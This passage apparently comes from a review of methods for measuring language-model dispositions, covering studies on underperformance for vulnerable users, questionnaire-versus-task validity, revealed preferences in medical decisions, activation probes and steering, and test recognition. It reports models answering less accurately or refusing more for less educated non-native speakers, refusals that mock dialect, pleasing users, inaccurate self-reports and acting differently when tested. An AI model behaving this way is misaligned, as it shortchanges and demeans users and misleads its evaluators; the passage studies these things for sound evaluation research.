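The same problem arises when the added context describes the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country, and a control condition had no biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have since replaced.

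On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than in the control condition. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small losses were not significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country mattered less, and GPT-4 and Llama performed essentially the same for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, but better than the control for the Chinese users and the American men.

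Biographies of educated users also added text but did not cause the same losses, so distraction can't explain this pattern. But the researchers wrote many of the biographies with a language model and acknowledge that they may be caricatures. The results may therefore exaggerate how models treat real people who mention their schooling or make mistakes in English.

Part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals, because the researchers included refused questions in the total when calculating accuracy. Claude refused 3.61% of questions in the control condition and almost 11% when the user was a less educated non-native speaker. If it had correctly answered 80% of the questions it didn't refuse in both conditions, refusals alone would have lowered its score from 77% to 71%. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than they refused in the control condition, so their drops in accuracy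 on TruthfulQA must have come from wrong answers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may contain prejudice against non-native speakers, or the people who rated answers during training may have preferred those that confirmed their own mistaken beliefs. In the second case, a model would have learned to tell users what they probably already think, which is a disposition to please them rather than to work less carefully for them.

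The model may also have been playing the person in the biography instead of answering that person. Some of Claude's refusals suggest this, because they contained mocking imitations of dialect and broken English. A model playing someone with little schooling might choose a wrong answer because the character would. Imitation and a wish to please should both hurt performance most on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are often things people believe, and the losses were more consistent there. But carelessness could also produce this difference, because SciQ was much easier for the models.

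A tester could keep the biographies but add that a teacher will mark the answers against a textbook. If the model had been imitating the user or trying to please them, it should then do about as well as in the control condition, but if it takes less care over questions from such users, it should still do worse.

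## Do different measures of the same disposition agree?

When a model writes worse code for one client, an auditor may attribute the difference to a preference. If that explanation is right, the model should also choose that client less often and rate it lower. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

According to *Self-Report Measures of Procrastination Exhibit Inconsistent Concurrent Validity*, a valid measure must be reliable, related to what theory connects with it, and unrelated to what theory does not. Suppose a tester infers how cautious 20 models are from their errors in reading comprehension. If the score correlates at 0.3 with how often the models turn down gambles and at 0.8 with their vocabulary, the score mostly measures vocabulary. A valid score should also predict behaviour that the tester didn't use to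 construct it.

### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks in people

Different measures of the same disposition often disagree in humans. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, note growing evidence that questionnaires and behavioural tasks correlate only weakly, although psychologists often treat them as interchangeable. They attribute the weak correlation to the poor reliability of many tasks and to the different processes by which people respond to the two kinds of measure.

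A task records performance, such as a reaction time, while a questionnaire asks people to reflect on how they usually behave. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites a related explanation, that questionnaires measure typical performance and tasks measure maximum performance. For example, someone who can stop herself from pressing a key when an experimenter tells her to may still shop on impulse, in which case the task measured her ability rather than the disposition measured by the questionnaire.

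Some of the least reliable tasks produce effects that almost every laboratory can repeat, which makes the reliability problem less obvious. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains that "reliable" has two meanings. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly everyone, while researchers who compare individuals call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time. Consistent ranking requires the lasting differences between people to be large compared with measurement error.

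If a task slows everyone by almost exactly 100 milliseconds, the effect is easy to reproduce, but it hardly varies between people, so small measurement errors determine how they rank.

Hedge and colleagues gave seven well-known tasks to students twice, three weeks apart. The same students also filled in a questionnaire on impulsivity. The table gives the reliability of some of the scores, with two numbers where two groups took the task:

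| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70–0.91 |
| Pressing a key when the rule is to hold back | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Slowing when a colour word has ink of another colour (Stroop task) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Slowing when surrounding arrows point the other way (flanker task) | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters that form it | 0 |

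Researchers have used the task with large and small letters to measure a person's disposition to see the whole before the parts. The average effect was highly robust, but a student's score in one session did not predict their score in the next.

The flanker task shows how this happens. In the first group, the measurement error was 15 milliseconds for the slowing and 24 for the simple response time when all the arrows pointed the same way. But the reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.74 imply that the standard deviation between students was about 12 milliseconds for the slowing and about 40 for the simple response time, ignoring any change that affected the whole group. Subtracting one response time from another removed most of the differences between students. Scores for visual and verbal thinking have the same problem.

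How much unreliable scores weaken a correlation depends on both measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and a task has a reliability of 0.40, a true correlation of 0.50 between them would appear as 0.28. A perfect correlation would still appear as 0.57, so poor reliability alone can't explain a correlation near zero.

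When Hedge and colleagues applied this correction to their own tasks, the correlation between failing to hold back a key press and needing longer to cancel a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, so these two tasks may measure nearly the same thing. The correlation between slowing on the Stroop task and slowing on the flanker task rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, although psychologists often assume that both depend on a single ability to control responses.

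Testers can design tasks that measure differences between people more reliably. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions of decision-conflict tasks that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials, partly by encouraging people to process the conflicting information. An incidental task used to rank subjects may need a similar redesign, even if its average effect is already clear.

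### Which measure to believe

Evidence from humans does not support automatically trusting an indirect measure over a questionnaire. In a French study of students from low-income schools, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks* found that a behavioural task was worse than questionnaires at predicting outcomes related to social and emotional skills. Questionnaires filled in by teachers correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results, although researchers had expected them to be the worst method. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, reports that the psychologists Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski make a similar case against implicit measures such as the implicit association test.

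But self-reports can also be negatively related to the ability they describe. In one experiment in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who said they monitored their own thinking closely were somewhat worse at judging whether their answers to a reasoning test were right. People had answered the questionnaire consistently (its internal reliability was 0.86). To decide between two measures that disagree, a tester needs to know which one better predicts behaviour that neither covers.

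### What models report and what they do

Such comparisons have had mixed results in language models. *The Personality Illusion* found that training models to follow instructions made their self-reported personality traits more stable, but that the traits did not reliably predict behaviour. This could mean that models lack consistent dispositions, or that broad traits are the wrong thing to ask about. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour is rarely above about 0.20.

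Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested the second possibility on 11 models. They used one questionnaire on the five main personality traits and another on attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The models then did four tasks: a card game with a risk of loss, a test of conformity, a test of whether they report and revise their confidence honestly, and a word-association test for stereotypes. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as different system prompts and degrees of randomness. They asked whether the runs with a stronger stated intention or attitude also showed more of the behaviour. In some runs the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, and in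 others they were in separate ones. The last column of the table shows how well the behaviour itself matched between these two arrangements:

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

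When both parts were in one conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the word associations. The personality traits predicted almost nothing. Only three of their 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

The conformity result shows why testers should separate the questionnaire from the task. Models answered the questionnaire fairly similarly in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed completely once the questionnaire was no longer in view. Asking a model to evaluate a behaviour had apparently prompted it to behave that way. The correlation of 0.47 therefore reflected the test's influence more than any lasting tendency to conform.

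On average, using separate conversations weakened the correlation for honesty less, but models differed widely. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The same-conversation correlation measures something different from the human correlation that Kocielnik and colleagues say it matches. Human studies test whether people who intend to do something more than others are also more likely to do it, while this study tests whether one model's behaviour varies with its stated intentions across settings. A model could therefore have a correlation of 0.67 for honesty even if it is less honest than every other model.

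The word-association result is harder to interpret. Runs in which a model scored higher on intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the same pattern could arise if one of the system prompts both encouraged good intentions and made stereotyped answers more likely. The correlation was stable, so it is probably real, but it does not show that the model was trying to suppress bias.

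### When the two questions are different

Measures can also disagree because they test different things. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models to endorse or reject 23 general principles, then gave them specific choices where each principle seemed to apply. They compared how often a model favoured a principle in general with how often its choices followed it. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half of the specific choices, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

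Some of these deviations are not clear contradictions. In one example, the model says whether people generally care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then plays a man called Peter who chooses between an attractive woman and a richer one. A model can believe that most people prefer looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. In another example, a model that says it should avoid gender stereotypes must call a nurse "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A single "she" is weak evidence of a stereotype, but always choosing "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would be better evidence.

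### Costs inferred from medical decisions

It is easier to compare a stated preference with a revealed one when both are numbers on the same scale. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, a model estimated the probability, p, that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected cost of each choice is:

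diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a model, when asked, rates a missed illness as 10 times as bad as a false alarm and deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected losses for a patient with a 10% chance of illness are 0.9 for diagnosing it, 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If it rules the illness out instead, and it does treat deferring as half as bad as a false alarm, its choice implies that it treats a missed illness as less than 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues used many such choices to estimate the losses that best fitted each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness.

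They then calculated how many decisions matched the cheapest choice under each set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reports of how bad it considered each kind of error matched its behaviour less often than the roughly one-third expected by chance. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

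The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of decisions used to score them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so a very low cost of deferring would fit nearly all their decisions. Predicting new behaviour is a fairer test. The researchers told the models to use specific costs, and used the inferred costs to predict how much each model's decisions would improve. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56, which is reasonable evidence that the inferred costs describe something real.

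The predictions did not hold for every prompt. When the researchers gave the models the correct probabilities, the predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. Seeing an explicit probability made the models less willing to defer, so the prompt changed their apparent preference as well as their belief.

### From preference tests to strategic games

Preferences inferred from one kind of choice may also fail to predict choices of another kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) compared 15 established preference tests with three games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. One was a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and the others involved a collective risk and a shared resource that players could exhaust.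 The researchers used 24 persona descriptions to vary how much models should care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

Preferences estimated from the 15 tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game somewhat predicted behaviour in the others.

A game is harder to interpret than a simple test because a selfish-looking choice can have other causes. Suppose a model takes 10 fish from a lake and leaves none for later, when taking five each round would have fed everyone for years. It may not care about the other players, or it may not have thought beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated each model's preferences along with how far ahead it planned, how much it discounted the future, how often it repeated its last move and how randomly it chose. Including these features improved predictions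 of held-out choices.

Some of what carried over between the games could be habits of decision-making rather than preferences, since a model that plans badly or repeats itself in one game may do the same in another. The games also resemble one another more than they resemble the tests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a general preference than agreement between a game and a test would have been. Slama and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since preferences that almost perfectly predicted a model's advice on donations had at most a tiny effect on its reading comprehension.

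### Predicting preferences from internal activations

Researchers can also look for a preference inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers called activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations represent how much a model likes a task.

They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a rating to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the rating from the activations at the end of the task's text:

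predicted rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are activations, and training sets the weights, w, and the constant, b. For each model, the researchers used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe and another 1,000 to choose a setting that prevents overfitting. On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

A probe could still achieve a high correlation by recognising only the topic of each task. If a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, for example, such a probe will predict its ratings quite well. To make topic recognition less useful, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87.

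They also trained a baseline probe on numbers that a separate program produces to represent a text's content. This baseline has the same information about each task, but not the activations of the model whose choices it must predict. If it had predicted those choices as well as the original probes did, there would be no reason to think that the original probes were detecting anything beyond content. The original probes did better on both models, and their advantage grew on unseen topics. The baseline is a demanding comparison because its numbers may also capture how good or bad the text sounds.

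### The same task under another persona

A stronger check is to keep the task the same and change the preference. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and added a response that carried out the task. They compared the default assistant with a prompted evil persona. The table gives the average score for the harmful tasks on Gemma minus the score for the harmless ones:

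| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations changed sign. The baseline moved in the same direction, so the conversation's wording probably explains part of the change, but not the reversal. The probe also tracked the effects of smaller changes. When the prompt told a model that it adored or hated something such as cheese, shifts in the probe's scores for related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with shifts in the model's choices.

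The probe's direction could also change Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the range of strengths they tested, the chance of choosing a task went from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. The same methods produced no similar effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's ratings better. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same information to choose.

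The probe carried over only partly to other personas. The evil persona's ratings correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted them at 0.24. This suggests that the two personas share some representation of preference, but 0.24 is too low to measure the evil persona's preferences accurately. A probe trained on the default assistant was essentially useless on a version of Qwen that had been fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to be sadistic.

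### Activations as a second marker

A probe of this kind could provide the second marker that accuracy lacks. Suppose a model answers more questions correctly when one charity benefits than when another does. The tester could use the same questions for both charities, as Slama and colleagues did, and read the probe's score just before each answer. If preference causes the gap, the score should be higher for the favoured charity. The questions whose scores drop most when the other charity benefits should also have the most extra errors.

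The passages have to be the same because a hard passage could lower both the probe's score and the accuracy. The text-only baseline would show how much of the difference in scores the charity's name could produce by itself.

The tester could then lower the preference score artificially while the model reads passages with no charity attached. If accuracy falls, and a random change of the same size doesn't lower it, reluctance can cause errors in this model. If the score changes but accuracy doesn't, the model may have a preference that never affects how carefully it reads.

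The probe would be only partly independent evidence, because it is trained on choices. It could inherit a flaw in those choices, such as a tendency to avoid anything that sounds controversial. It also separates true statements from false ones, so a low score may reflect disbelief as much as dislike. However, the researchers didn't train it on right and wrong answers, so agreement between its scores and accuracy would be real evidence.

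### People and models as subjects

Models have some advantages over people as test subjects. A tester can start a new conversation in which the model has no record of an earlier questionnaire, whereas a person will still remember it during the next task. Testers can also change a model's activations directly and repeat a test thousands of times. People get tired, and *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found, with more than 250 participants, that a stable individual score may require testing on more than one day.

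Repeating a prompt averages out random error, but not the effects of the prompt's wording. Suppose true differences between models have a variance of 4, and each model responds to a prompt's wording in its own way, which adds a variance of 12. Even with unlimited runs, the reliability with a single prompt is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Averaging over 12 wordings reduces the added variance from 12 to 1 and raises the reliability to 0.80. With a fixed budget, adding prompts is therefore often better than running the same one more times.

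A tester also has to ask whether a measured disposition belongs to the model or only to the persona it was using. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all of a model's personas and found no clear evidence of one. A result from the default assistant applies to that persona, so a developer who gives the model another name and personality should test it again.

A persona can also affect one measure more than another. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 character descriptions in place of the varied settings. The models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But their correlation with behaviour in separate conversations rose only to 0.09 for conformity and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. So a character may describe itself consistently and still behave in ways its description doesn't predict.

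### When the subject recognises the test

People and models may perform differently if they recognise that someone is testing them. This can make two measures agree for the wrong reason. If a subject recognises both a questionnaire and a task as tests of honesty, it may be unusually honest in both, and the tester will find a consistent disposition that is absent at other times.

Two measures can also disagree because the subject recognises only one of them as a test. It may then adjust its answers to a questionnaire but not its work on an incidental task whose purpose it has missed. To show this has happened, the tester needs separate evidence that the subject recognised only one of the tests.

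A subject may also realise that a task is a test without knowing what the tester wants to learn, and might then try harder on every question. The difference in accuracy between the two charities remains if both scores rise equally, but if both come close to 100% it disappears, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the subject has no preference.
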